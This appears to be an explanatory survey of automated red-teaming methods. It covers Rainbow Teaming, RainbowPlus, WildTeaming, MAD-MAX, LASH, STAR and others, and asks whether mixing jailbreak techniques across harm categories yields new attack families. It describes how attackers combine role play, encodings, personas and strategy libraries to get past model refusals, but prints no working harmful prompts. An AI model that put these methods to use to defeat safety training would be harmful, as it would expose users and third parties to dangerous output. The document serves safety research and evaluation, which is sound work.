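# Recombining attack prompts across categories in automated red-teaming, and whether it yields new attack families

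## What does it mean to recombine attack prompts across categories?

Automated red-teaming uses programs, often language models themselves, to search for prompts that make another language model break its safety rules. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud, and researchers call a prompt that gets past the refusal a jailbreak. People still write jailbreaks by hand, but a program can write and test thousands of them, and many of these programs save work by reusing what has worked before. They apply an attack from one kind of harm to another, or they join parts of two attacks. The researchers who build them often call the results novel. Whether they are depends on what the program recombined, and the literature uses "category" and "combination" rather loosely.

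### The loop and its score

Most automated red-teaming runs as a loop. An attacker, usually a language model, writes a prompt, and the target, which is the model under test, responds. A judge, which may be a person, a text-matching rule or another language model, decides whether the target complied, and the attacker uses that verdict to write its next prompt. The prompts or methods that start the loop are its seeds. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes two common ways of running the attacker. The attacker either invents strategies by trial and error, which tends to yield a narrow band of successful attacks, or draws harmful requests and jailbreak tactics from large public collections and combines them at random. Developers learn little from a search that keeps finding the same trick, and recombining is an easy way to push the search elsewhere.

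The usual measure of success is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, for which the judge finds that the target complied. Counting by attempt and counting by goal can give quite different rates for the same target. Suppose a red team has ten harmful goals and lets the attacker make five attempts at each. The judge finds compliance in ten of the fifty attempts, spread across four of the goals. The ASR is 10/50, or 20%, by attempt, and 4/10, or 40%, by goal if one success is enough.

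Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much the two counts can differ. If a goal has probability *p* of success on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. They take *K* = 392 from a published comparison of two attacks, one of which had that many sampled responses per goal. With an illustrative *p* of 0.01, the result is about 0.98. They also tested Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023, on 160 plain requests with no attack added. When they sampled fifty responses per request at a very random setting, the judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests, though they note that some of the requests were not very harmful. A hybrid attack scored on the best of fifty attempts therefore has to beat plain repetition before its success can be credited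 to the mixing.

The judge also makes mistakes, and these do not cancel out. Let α be the true share of successes, TPR the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected ASR is then TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α). With α = 0.1, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.1, this comes to 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, nearly double the true rate, even though the judge is right 90% of the time. The error can grow when the same judge steers the search and supplies the final score, since the attacker may then settle on prompts that exploit the judge's errors. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports a 100% ASR on all 36 of its targets, and states openly that its search used the judge in both roles and stopped as soon as the judge accepted a response. The figure therefore measures how often the search found an accepted response within its budget,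 not how often the resulting prompt would work on a fresh attempt.

### Risk category and attack style

"Category" has two main senses. A risk category is the kind of harm a prompt asks for, such as fraud or violence. An attack style is the kind of persuasion or disguise the prompt uses, such as role play or deliberate misspelling. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, call these "hazard categories" and "attack categories" and treat them as independent, since each technique can be paired with many harms, and vice versa. Their benchmark depends on this independence. They sent eight models 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of eleven risk categories, first unaltered and then rewritten with known attack techniques. The average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Because the harms were the same in both rounds, the rise must come from the attack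 techniques or from the way the judge reacted to the rewritten material.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), an influential search method tested on models that are now old, uses the two dimensions as the axes of a grid. It lists ten risk categories and ten attack styles and looks for a successful prompt for every pair. In the paper's illustration, a prompt about criminal planning that uses role play becomes the starting point for a prompt about fraud that uses misspellings. Because both labels change in a single step, it is easy to overlook that the two changes have quite different effects.

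If a program takes a role-play attack written for fraud and aims it at another harm, the request changes but the technique stays the same. The result can be useful because it shows that the weakness extends beyond fraud. If the program instead keeps the fraud request and replaces the role play with misspellings, the technique changes, but only to one the designers had already listed. Neither swap produces anything outside the listed harms and techniques, unless the rewriting model strays from the label it was given. To get a new kind of attack by recombination, the program would have to combine two techniques so that they do something together that neither does alone.

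Some papers instead use "attack" to mean the procedure that finds a prompt. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates the search strategy, which generates and selects candidate prompts, from the carrier strategy, which packages the harmful intent. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 932 papers on attacks against language models, makes the same distinction. Its example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses a model's internal gradients to find a string of characters to append to a request. The survey classifies GCG as a way of generating attacks and the string it produces as obfuscation. A claim to have combined two attacks may therefore refer to combining two disguises, or to pairing one disguise with a search procedure previously used for another. The second kind of combination may well find prompts faster without changing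 why they work.

### One parent or two

Searches of this kind borrow their vocabulary from evolutionary computation, where a program improves a population of candidates over many rounds. Mutation makes a new candidate from one parent, while crossover uses two or more. As a harmless example, *EPOCH* (2026) describes a program that evolves heuristics, which are short procedures for solving optimisation problems. Its four mutation operators respectively simplify the parent, add a new component, replace a component that distinguishes poorly between choices, and repair the parent's main weakness. Its single crossover operator takes two parents, and one form of it prompts a language model for a heuristic that combines their strengths.

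By this standard, much of what red-teamers describe as recombination across categories is mutation. In Rainbow Teaming, the rewriting model receives one parent prompt and the names of the desired risk category and attack style. It rewrites the prompt once for the new risk and again for the new style. The model receives the other category only as a label with some examples of how to write for it, so no second attack contributes material.

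Some methods do apply true crossover to attack prompts. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026), on models that handle images as well as text, uses both mutation and crossover. Mutation keeps a prompt's intent and varies its surface, including the style. Crossover transfers the high-level structure of one successful attack to another prompt, whose intent stays fixed. Alotaibi and Ahmed go further with "semantic crossover", in which a language model combines complementary techniques from different strategy families. They believe it is the first language-model-guided operator with several parents in this field, but that claim probably needs some qualification because the multi-modal work appeared a few months earlier.

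The number of parent prompts does not determine how new the resulting prompt is. A mutation can add a component that no earlier candidate had, as one of the operators in *EPOCH* is designed to do. A crossover that moves a known structure onto a different request applies an old technique to a new subject, just as changing the risk category does. Among crossovers, only those that combine techniques from two sources into one attack could produce something newer, and even then the techniques are familiar. The fourteen strategy families that Alotaibi and Ahmed combine, for example, come from the published literature.

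### The parts of an attack

FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests the safeguards of commercial models, uses more exact terms. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a single attack technique a primitive. A composite combines two or more primitives and specifies how they fit together. The tester fills in the remaining details, such as the exact text or the file format, to produce a variant, then runs and scores that variant.

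Primitives differ in function. A core strategy carries the harmful request and could be used as an attack by itself. An augmentation strengthens an attack without carrying the request, for instance by giving the target a persona or appealing to a false authority. A transformation changes the form of the content, for example by encoding it or converting text to an image. A follow-up is a fixed message the tester sends after the target's first response, often to ask for more detail.

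For example, suppose a restaurant's chatbot has instructions never to reveal the ingredients of the house soup, and a tester wants to know whether it will. A scene from a play about the soup would be the core strategy. Giving the chatbot a persona would be an augmentation, changing the alphabet would be a transformation, and asking the chatbot to expand on its response would be a follow-up. Using another play with the same plan would produce another variant of the same composite, and asking about the bread instead of the soup wouldn't change the composite either.

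FAR.AI's set of 67 primitives (23 core strategies, 21 augmentations, 17 transformations and 6 follow-ups) gives over a hundred million variants, even with no more than one transformation per attack. All of these variants are arrangements of the same 67 techniques. Timm and colleagues also adapt published attacks instead of copying them, on the grounds that providers patch the exact wording of widely circulated attacks, while the underlying mechanism can still work in a new version. For the same reason, a reworded seed, which uses its seed's technique in different wording, can succeed where the seed fails without introducing a new technique.

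### Wording, strategies and code

What a program can recombine depends on the form in which it stores attacks. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the prompt, the textual strategy and the executable skill. The soup example can illustrate all three.

At the level of wording, the program stores finished prompts, such as one that asks for the soup within a play and another that asks for it on an inspection form. It can splice their sentences or have a language model merge them, but the texts alone don't show which part made each prompt succeed. At the level of strategy, the program stores descriptions, such as "put the request inside a fiction" and "present the request as a form to complete". A language model can then write a new text that follows both. The descriptions may still omit details needed to complete the attack, such as what to do after a refusal.

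Code fills that gap because a program that asks about the soup can keep a record of earlier responses, call a second model to rewrite its question, and choose its next step based on the response. Ma and colleagues write such a skill as a function *s*: (*x*, *M*, ξ) ↦ (τ, *y*). It takes a goal *x*, a target *M*, and resources and settings ξ, and returns the whole exchange τ along with the final response *y*. Their system starts with 47 such skills and can produce new ones in three ways. Revision improves one parent and keeps its central mechanism. Combination takes two parents and may reorganise their internal structure so that a mechanism from one changes how the other operates. In the soup case, one program's record of responses might determine when the other rewrites its question. Discovery prescribes no parent, although the model that proposes the new skill sees the existing ones as context.

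Until recently, this last level took a lot of work because someone had to turn each published attack into working code that was compatible with the rest. Fang and colleagues used language models to convert 30 published attacks, which took an average of 28 minutes each. The reproduced success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points.

### New attacks or new arrangements

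Researchers disagree about what to expect from this mixing. Samvelyan and colleagues take a hopeful view in Rainbow Teaming, arguing that a prompt that works for one category can act as a stepping stone to "new adversarial strategies across different categories". Alotaibi and Ahmed say that their crossover synthesises novel attacks, and Ma and colleagues trace many of their strongest attacks to new combinations of reusable mechanisms. This view is reasonable because a target model may recognise a role play and an unusual format separately but fail when they are combined, because its training never covered that case.

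Sceptics expect recombination to rearrange known attacks rather than produce new families. Human attackers already combine techniques routinely. In the red-teaming challenge that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses, most dialogues had more than one technique label, and role play appeared 331 times as part of a combined attack. Iyer and colleagues found that researchers often rediscover attacks with slight variations. GCG alone goes by 29 names in their corpus, and only about a fifth of newly reported attacks extend their taxonomy. That is still a substantial share, and it covers attacks of every origin, not just recombined ones. More directly, Timm and colleagues found that attacks composed by an expert mostly hit weak points that random mixtures had already exposed.

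Part of the disagreement is over the word "new", which can mean anything from a fresh wording to a technique nobody has used before. For defence, the important question is whether recombination yields new attack families, meaning groups of attacks that succeed for the same reason and that the same defence can stop. If a hybrid belongs to the same family as one of its parts, a developer who has defended against that part has also defended against the hybrid. Showing that recombination yields new families requires hybrids for which this isn't true, and these are at least possible. Iyer and colleagues sort attacks into a table by the attacker's aim and the layer of defence that the attack gets around. Five of its 24 cells are empty, and two of those, by their account, could only hold compound attacks that get past two layers at once.

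## How does a search over prompts cross categories?

A search can move material between categories only if it keeps prompts worth reusing. Many optimisers keep only the highest-scoring solutions. Quality-diversity search, a branch of evolutionary computation, instead looks for a collection of good solutions that differ along axes the designer has chosen. Samvelyan and colleagues applied this approach to attack prompts in Rainbow Teaming. Rainbow Teaming adapts MAP-Elites, a simple method that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015.

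### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites uses two functions. A fitness function *f*(*x*) measures how good a solution *x* is, and a descriptor function *d*(*x*) describes what kind of solution it is by giving its position on the chosen axes. The archive divides those axes into cells and holds at most one solution in each. For every cell *z*, the search looks for the solution with the highest *f*(*x*) among those with *d*(*x*) = *z*.

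The program starts by putting some random solutions into the archive. In each iteration, it picks a solution from the archive at random, alters it slightly, and measures the fitness and descriptor of the result. The descriptor determines which cell the new solution belongs to. If that cell is empty or holds a less fit solution, the program stores the new one there as the cell's "elite". Otherwise, it discards the new solution.

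*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), a doctoral thesis, gives a harmless example by applying the method to TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. Each solution was a starting position for the ball and twenty players, which the search altered with small random shifts. The ball's location placed the position in one of 160 cells, each covering an area of the pitch. A position had high fitness if another program got a better result from it against TiZero than TiZero got against a copy of itself. When a shift moved the ball into a neighbouring cell, the new position competed with the position already stored there. The search didn't aim at any particular area, so it crossed categories by chance.

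### One iteration of Rainbow Teaming

Rainbow Teaming crosses categories deliberately. Its solutions are prompts, and each cell is a pair of a risk category and an attack style. A language model alters the prompts, because there is no obvious way to add a small random number to a sentence. MAP-Elites alters a solution and then measures which cell the result belongs in, whereas Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first and instructs the model to write a prompt for it.

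The grid below has three risk categories and three styles instead of the original ten of each. P1 to P9 are stored prompts. The number beside each prompt is its fitness, the probability assigned by the safety classifier Llama Guard that the target's response is unsafe.

| | Style 1 | Style 2 | Style 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | P1 (0.9) | P2 (0.6) | P3 (0.3) |
| Risk B | P4 (0.7) | P5 (0.2) | P6 (0.5) |
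| Risk C | P7 (0.4) | P8 (0.5) | P9 (0.8) |

The program draws a parent uniformly from the archive, so each prompt has a one in nine chance. Suppose it draws P1, which already works well. It then draws a different cell for the child, favouring cells with low fitness. A cell with fitness *F* gets the weight *e*^(−*F*/*t*), where *t* is a temperature that Samvelyan and colleagues set to 0.1. With the fitness values in the grid, P5's cell has a 61% chance of being drawn, P3's 23%, P7's 8% and P9's less than 0.2%. (The published pseudocode omits the minus sign, which would send the search back to cells it has already solved. This contradicts the accompanying text, so it is probably a slip.) Suppose the program draws P5's cell, which combines Risk B with Style 2.

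The rewriting model receives P1 and the two new labels. It first rewrites P1 for Risk B, using the same worked examples as for every other risk category. It then rewrites the result for Style 2, using examples that the researchers wrote for that style. The text from the first step would fit P4's cell (Risk B, Style 1), but the program discards it without testing it there.

Before querying the target, the program checks that the finished text, C, is more than a light edit of its parent, P1. It drops any candidate whose BLEU score against its parent is 0.6 or higher. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences two texts share. About 24% of candidates in the experiments failed this check. Because the program compares C only with P1, C could still be a near copy of another prompt in the archive.

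Next, the target responds to C. The judge, which in these experiments was Llama 2 70B from 2023, compares this response with the stored response to P5 and picks the more harmful one, without being given either prompt. The program calls the judge four times and presents the responses in both orders, because order can bias a language model's choice. If C wins the vote, it replaces P5, and the program records its fitness, say 0.65. If the cell had been empty, the program would have added C without a comparison, however weak it was, so even a full archive can contain unsuccessful attacks.

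Samvelyan and colleagues use fitness only to choose which category a new prompt should target, not to decide whether it replaces the existing one. This is partly because fitness scores have a maximum, and no later candidate can beat a prompt that has reached it. Comparing two responses directly avoids this limit, since one can always be judged more harmful than the other.

P1 stays where it was and can become a parent again. Since P5's old cell is now much fitter, the next draw will probably pick a different cell, and P3's cell has a 57% chance. A full run repeats the procedure 2,000 times on batches of prompts. Each iteration takes two calls to the rewriting model, one to the target and four to the judge.

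### What the child inherits

C has only one parent, so this is a mutation, no matter how far apart the two cells are. P5 was used only as the prompt that C had to outperform.

Repeated mutation can still mix styles to some extent. If C keeps traces of Style 1 beneath Style 2, its own child might keep traces of both beneath Style 3. After a few generations, the archive could contain a hybrid that no crossover produced. The hybrid would be hard to notice because each prompt is filed under the style specified for its mutation, and no classifier checks whether the prompt has that style. Samvelyan and colleagues deliberately left the classifier out because it could make mistakes. The risk category is checked a little more closely, since Llama Guard, when scoring the finished archive, counts a success only if the response violates the labelled category.

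### The stepping-stones argument

The search starts from P1, rather than having the model write a fresh prompt for Risk B in Style 2, because an attack that works for criminal planning might need only small changes to work for hacking, according to Samvelyan and colleagues. Each successful attack then becomes a starting point for attacks in other cells.

The argument assumes that what makes a prompt work is partly independent of the harm it asks for and survives rewriting. This is plausible when only the risk category changes. It is less clear when the style changes too, because the style is meant to be the method of attack and the rewriting model is instructed to replace it. If C still benefits from P1's success, the benefit must come from something the style label doesn't cover, such as tone or framing, or from a part of Style 1 that the model failed to remove.

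A prompt doesn't have to succeed to be a useful stepping stone. Samvelyan and colleagues also used Rainbow Teaming to look for trivia questions that a small model gets wrong and a larger one gets right. A question that fails this test is still added to the archive if its cell is empty, with a fitness of 0.1 instead of 1, so that later mutations can start from it.

The football experiment offers some support. Samvelyan compared the full search with a version that generated new positions from scratch and filed them in the same grid. This version kept up at first but then fell behind, which he attributes to its not building on earlier finds. Rainbow Teaming likewise beat versions of itself that didn't reuse old prompts or didn't change cells. These results measure how well a search fills the grid, so they don't test the argument's claim that it finds new strategies.

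### Keeping more than one prompt per cell

In the worked example, accepting C meant losing P5, even if P5 relied on quite a different trick. Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, remove that restriction. Each cell holds a set of prompts, and a candidate *x*′ joins the set if its fitness exceeds a threshold η:

*G*[*z*] ← *G*[*z*] ∪ {*x*′ : *f*(*x*′) > η}

Here *G*[*z*] is the content of cell *z*, and *f*(*x*′) is the judge's probability that the response is unsafe. Dang and colleagues set η to 0.6, so with a fitness of 0.65, C would join P5 instead of replacing it. With a fitness of 0.5, C would probably still have replaced P5 in Rainbow Teaming, but RainbowPlus would reject it. The new rule keeps more of the prompts that work, but it discards weak prompts that might have led to better ones.

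The change in storage also explains the change in judging. RainbowPlus generates twenty candidates per iteration, and comparing them all with the occupants of a cell that held a hundred prompts would take 2,000 comparisons. Scoring each candidate once takes at most twenty evaluations. Scoring brings back the ceiling that Samvelyan and colleagues wanted to avoid, but the ceiling matters less when a prompt only has to pass a threshold rather than beat another prompt.

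In a test on the 2024 model Ministral 8B, RainbowPlus produced about 10,400 distinct prompts, or roughly a hundred per cell, and Rainbow Teaming produced 100 in total. These counts are a poor guide to how many techniques the prompts contain. Dang and colleagues report similar diversity for the two methods, but for RainbowPlus they measured only one prompt per cell because their measure was too slow for the full set. They also report an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.55% for RainbowPlus and 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming on this model. The 95.55% figure comes from one of six seed datasets and counts only the prompt with the highest fitness in each cell. Both programs give each child one parent and assign it to a cell from a predefined list, so the gap in success rates is not evidence for or against crossing categories.

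### Training the attacker

Rainbow Teaming gives an existing model a parent prompt and asks for a new version. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) instead searches over the models that write the prompts. It trains these attackers by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely.

In the usual form of this training, the attacker π_θ writes a prompt *x*, the target responds with *y*, and a judge gives the exchange a harm score *r*(*x*, *y*). The training maximises the average of

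*r*(*x*, *y*) − λ · *D*_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where *D*_KL measures how far the attacker has drifted from a reference model π_ref, and λ sets the penalty for drifting. Nothing in the formula rewards variety, and attackers trained in this way tend to produce very similar prompts. Earlier researchers added a bonus for unusual wording or for distance between sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Wang and colleagues object that prompts can differ on both measures and still use the same style to ask for the same kind of harm.

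They therefore give the attacker a risk category and attack style to aim for, and reward it partly for matching them. They store the examples that the attackers learn from in a MAP-Elites grid, so that easy successes in one cell don't crowd out the rest. They also train several specialised attackers, because a single one tends to miss parts of the grid.

An attacker model trained on examples from many cells may learn a pattern in one cell and use it in another. The pattern is stored in the model's parameters, so the finished prompt has no parent. In Rainbow Teaming, a researcher can compare C with P1 to see what changed. Without a parent for comparison, it is harder to tell whether a trained attacker's prompt is a reworded seed. The two approaches can be combined by using prompts from Rainbow Teaming as starting examples for the training.

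### Parents from different species

Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, study ToxSearch-S, a program that does true crossover. It groups prompts with similar texts into species instead of using a grid, and these species form and merge as the search goes on. One version converts each prompt into an embedding and computes the dissimilarity of two prompts as (1 − cosine similarity)/2, which is 0 for embeddings that point the same way and 1 for opposite ones. Prompts that aren't close enough to any others wait in a pool, which the program treats as one more species when it looks for parents.

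The program chooses parents in one of three modes. In the default mode, it picks one species at random and takes two parents from it, so the parents usually resemble each other. If it picks the pool, they may have little in common. In exploitation mode, it takes the best prompt of the best species and two other members of that species. Only exploration mode is designed to cross species, taking one parent from each of three species picked at random. If fewer than three are available, the program may pick the same species more than once. The program stops taking parents from a species that has gone too long without improvement.

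After an initial period in the default mode, ToxSearch-S switches to exploration when the best score has stopped improving, and to exploitation when the average score is flat or falling. Both conditions can hold at once. Shelar and Desell's formula lists exploitation first, which suggests that the search would then stay within one species, but they write that exploration begins whenever the best score has stalled for long enough. How often ToxSearch-S crosses species depends on which of these rules the program follows.

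Species don't match either kind of category used so far. Two prompts that use the same technique for the same harm can fall into different species if their wording differs enough, and one species can contain several techniques. Shelar and Desell found that species based on embeddings mostly stayed within one topic. Their starting prompts also came from collections of harmful questions rather than a library of jailbreaks, so exploration in that version probably combines topics more often than attack techniques.

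### Reusing a success on a new request

A search can also cross categories without merging or restyling anything. *Effective and Efficient Jailbreaks of Black-Box LLMs with Cross-Behavior Attacks* (Gohil, 2025) describes one such method, JCB. It moves between "behaviours", which are specific harmful requests that may or may not belong to the same risk category.

JCB begins with seeds that a language model writes once, all based on two themes that had worked well before. Every seed starts with a weight of 1. In each iteration, the program picks an unsolved request, draws a seed with probability proportional to its weight, and replaces some of the seed's words with synonyms, leaving the request unchanged. If the judge's score for the target's response is above a threshold, the program saves the result and adds 1 to the seed's weight.

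With three seeds, each starts with a one-in-three chance of being chosen. If the second seed succeeds on one request, the weights become 1, 2 and 1, and its chance of being chosen for the next request rises to one in two. Another success raises that to three in five. Failures don't lower a seed's weight, so a seed that gets lucky early is chosen more often and has more chances to increase its weight.

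Only this count carries over from one request to the next. Altered text that succeeds goes into the results but not back into the pool, and the next attempt starts from the original seed. At the end of a run, the pool contains the same seeds as at the beginning, with different weights. By the definitions used here, each successful prompt is a reworded seed. Gohil calls them "novel jailbreak prompts", and they may well be novel in the sense that no developer has trained a model on their exact wording.

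JCB nevertheless seems to be efficient. On the now-old Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, Gohil reports up to 94% fewer queries than earlier methods needed. Those methods differ from JCB in several respects, including their seeds and how they produce variations, so the savings can't all be attributed to the weights. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat efficiency as evidence of novelty, since a search can save many queries with a fixed pool of attacks.

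### What a fixed grid cannot record

Suppose the rewriting model is asked for Risk B in Style 2 but writes a prompt that fits none of the three styles and works for a reason nobody had thought of. Rainbow Teaming would file it under Style 2. Any ordinary Style 2 prompt that drew a slightly more harmful response could then replace it, leaving no trace of the technique in the archive. RainbowPlus would keep the prompt, but among a hundred or so others with the same label. The attackers that Wang and colleagues train would be less likely to write it at all, because part of their reward depends on matching a style from the list. A search with a fixed grid can therefore find an unlisted technique, but it cannot record that the technique is new.

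Hybrids raise a similar difficulty, because a prompt that combines Style 1 and Style 2 fits two columns of the grid and has none of its own. The designer could add a column for every pair, but ten styles make 45 pairs, so a grid with ten risk categories would grow from 100 cells to 550. A success in one of the new cells would only confirm that a combination the designer had already listed works, and combinations of three styles would still have no column.

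Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are fixed and suggest that later versions might discover categories automatically. In his thesis, Samvelyan sketches an archive that adds categories as unfamiliar attacks appear and that might no longer be a grid. He also proposes letting the rewriting instructions evolve and using several models as rewriters, which would widen the range of candidates.

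Deciding when to open a new category is difficult because the program would have to detect that a prompt fits none of the existing ones. Rainbow Teaming avoids this judgement by fixing the label in advance. ToxSearch-S opens new groups, or species, without a designer's list, but it does so based on how similar the texts are, so a new species may differ from the others only in its topic or an unusual choice of words.

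## How are whole strategies and attack programs combined?

Splicing two successful prompts can easily destroy what made them work. If a program joins the first half of the soup play to the second half of the inspection form, the play is cut off before anyone mentions soup, and the form loses the heading that made it look official. The program is more likely to preserve both techniques if it combines their descriptions instead.

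Searches over text also tend to repeat themselves. In *MAD-MAX*, Schoepf, Hameed and colleagues (2025) noticed that all four branches of an older search opened with the same role-play phrase. In *STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) call this repetition "strategy collapse" and attribute it to searches that keep exploiting what has already worked. Ma and colleagues' system, RedDarwin, evolves whole programs, partly to reuse the search procedures behind attacks whose wording developers have patched.

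### Choosing what to combine

A search over attack strategies needs a collection to draw from. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) built one from the prompts of ordinary chatbot users, who had not been asked to attack the chatbot. They collected about 16,850 prompts that had drawn harmful responses from a lightly safety-trained model, read around 200 of them, and named 35 tactics. GPT-4 then went through the whole collection, separated each prompt's plain request from its tactics, and defined any tactic that wasn't on the list. This produced about 105,000 entries, which fell to 5,688 after the researchers grouped definitions with similar meanings. The average prompt contained six tactics, so users were already combining them by hand.

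To build an attack, WildTeaming draws a few tactics *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ at random and asks an attacker model to rewrite a plain request *P* with them:

*A* ~ *M*_attack(· | *P*; *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ)

Two classifiers discard rewrites that have drifted off the request or become harmless, and the program then starts again with a new draw. In a test on Vicuna 7B, a 2023 model, these filters cut the average number of queries from 3.64 to 2.46 and left the ASR at 95.1%. Neither classifier checks whether the rewrite still uses the tactics, so the attacker can leave out one that doesn't fit or add a trick of its own without the filters catching it.

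A random draw also makes no use of earlier successes. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) criticises WildTeaming for this and replaces the random draw with a learned choice of combinations.

MAD-MAX uses a language model to choose which strategies to combine. Its library holds 129 strategies, 87 from a public red-teaming toolkit and 42 from a study of persuasion. They can form 8,256 pairs. The model first sorts the strategies into eleven clusters, ten of them borrowed from Rainbow Teaming. For each harmful goal, it reads the cluster descriptions and picks three clusters, then reads the strategies in those clusters and picks a pair for each of four branches. Choosing clusters first shortens the list of strategies the model has to read. Schoepf and colleagues have reason to want a short list, since they cite an earlier system whose performance fell once its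 memory held more than 25 examples.

GPT-4o refused to process so many attack descriptions at once, so Schoepf and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, to sort them and choose which strategies suited a goal and each other.

### Turning several ingredients into one prompt

MAD-MAX combines strategies first and then prompts. The attacker writes a prompt from each pair of strategies. After the judge scores the target's responses, the program keeps the best prompts and gives the attacker two at a time, always from different branches, to combine in the next round. A prompt with ancestors in branches A and D can draw on four strategies. A filter removes any prompt whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with another's, which catches only near copies.

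On 50 goals and two models that are now old, MAD-MAX succeeded on 97%, while TAP, the search it extends, succeeded on 66%. TAP writes several versions of a prompt, drops the weak ones and continues from the rest. The comparison changed the library, the merging and the filter together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of merging. Successful searches also took only about two rounds on average, and merging happens only at the end of a round, so many searches probably succeeded before the attacker received a merged pair.

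Nafi, Suya and colleagues (2026), in *LASH*, make the proportions of the mixture the thing to optimise. For each request, they run three existing attacks on small budgets and keep one prompt from each as a seed. The program assigns every seed a number *z*ᵢ and converts these numbers to weights that add up to 1:

*w*ᵢ = *e*^(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *e*^(*z*ⱼ)

With *z* = (1, 0, −1), the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A language model receives the request, the seeds and the weights, and writes one coherent prompt in which the heavier seeds should have more influence. The judge scores the target's response. The program keeps the best sets of numbers, adds small random changes to them, and tries again. It also tries different subsets of the seeds, starting with larger subsets, so that it can drop a seed that makes the combination worse.

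LASH mutates only the numbers in its recipe for combining seeds. It never alters the seeds or builds on the prompts it has composed. Each new recipe comes from a single earlier one, though every prompt made from it combines several seeds. The weights are less exact than they look, because they are instructions to a language model, which may write much the same prompt for 0.67 as for 0.6.

Nafi and colleagues tested whether the weights matter by making them all equal. On GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, the ASR fell from 85% to 24%. Some of this large drop may come from having fewer attempts, because three seeds allow only four subsets of two or more and equal weights give each subset a single recipe, while the full search can keep drawing new ones. Extra attempts may also explain some of LASH's advantage in their other comparison, where the baseline counted a success if any seed succeeded by itself.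 On Llama 2 7B, the mixtures reached 80% and the seeds 49%, but the seeds had one prompt each, while LASH could query the target up to 160 times per request and needed about 26 queries on average. GPT-4o mini also wrote the mixtures, guided the search and judged the final results.

Nafi and colleagues then looked for signs of the mixing inside the target model. In cases where every seed had failed and the mixture had succeeded, they copied internal activations between a failed run and the successful one. Activations from the successful run moved the failed run towards states typical of success, and the reverse swap moved the successful run towards failure. The researchers take this as evidence that LASH does more than improve the wording, but the evidence is rather weak, since a reworded seed that succeeded would presumably also leave the model in a state associated with compliance.

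LASH's seeds may also be less varied than described. Nafi and colleagues say they come from different attack families, but by "family" they mean a search method. The three methods are TAP, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, and Schoepf and colleagues point out that PAIR is TAP without branching or pruning. AutoDAN-Turbo does reuse a library of strategies, but all three methods could still return a role play, in which case LASH would be mixing three versions of one technique.

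### Swapping labels

The composing model can be taken out altogether. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, represents an attack as a short list of labels:

*g* = (*s*ₚ, *s*ₛ, *e*, ρ)

Mitra describes each attack with labels for a primary strategy, an optional secondary strategy, an encoding and a persona. Fixed templates turn the labels into a prompt. If one parent pairs strategy 1 with encoding A and another pairs strategy 2 with encoding B, crossover can produce a child with strategy 1 and encoding B. The child is always well-formed because the templates accept every combination. Mitra presents this as an advantage over editing raw text.

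A well-formed prompt can still be a poor combination, because two labels may fit the template but undermine each other. The advantage over text editing rests on a design argument that Mitra doesn't test. It is also unclear whether the experiments used crossover, because the settings include a crossover rate of 0.7 but the pseudocode shows only mutation.

The search uses six strategies and six encodings and cannot add new ones. The archive has one cell for each combination of primary strategy, encoding and prompt length. The secondary strategy doesn't affect which cell an attack goes in, so a hybrid competes for its cell with attacks that use the primary strategy alone. Every run used the same generic placeholder instead of a specific harmful request, and the judge only checked for phrases typical of a refusal. A high score therefore shows that the target didn't refuse, but not that it gave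 harmful help.

### Mixing strategies as vectors

STAR combines jailbreak strategies as steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that change what a model writes when added to its internal activations. Liu and colleagues asked a language model for 100 strategies and 100 paraphrases of each, then trained a vector for each strategy. Adding the role-play vector, for example, would tend to make a model describe role play when asked for a jailbreak strategy.

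They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the 100 vectors differ most. A new strategy starts as a random combination of those directions:

*v*_new = μ + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ,  *w*ᵢ ~ N(0, λᵢ)

Here μ is the average of the seed vectors, *c*ᵢ is a direction, and λᵢ is the variance of the seeds along it. If the seeds had a variance of 4 along the first direction and 1 along the second, about two-thirds of the random weights for the first would fall between −2 and 2, and about two-thirds of those for the second between −1 and 1. This makes the new vectors spread about as widely as the seeds. The program adds *v*_new to the model's activations and prompts it for a strategy, and the model generates a description that nobody specified. A second model, which Liu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, turns that description and a harmful request into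 a prompt.

A strategy made this way has no identifiable parents, since all 100 seeds contribute to μ and to the directions. The method also doesn't check compatibility. It draws the weights at random and uses whatever the model writes as the strategy.

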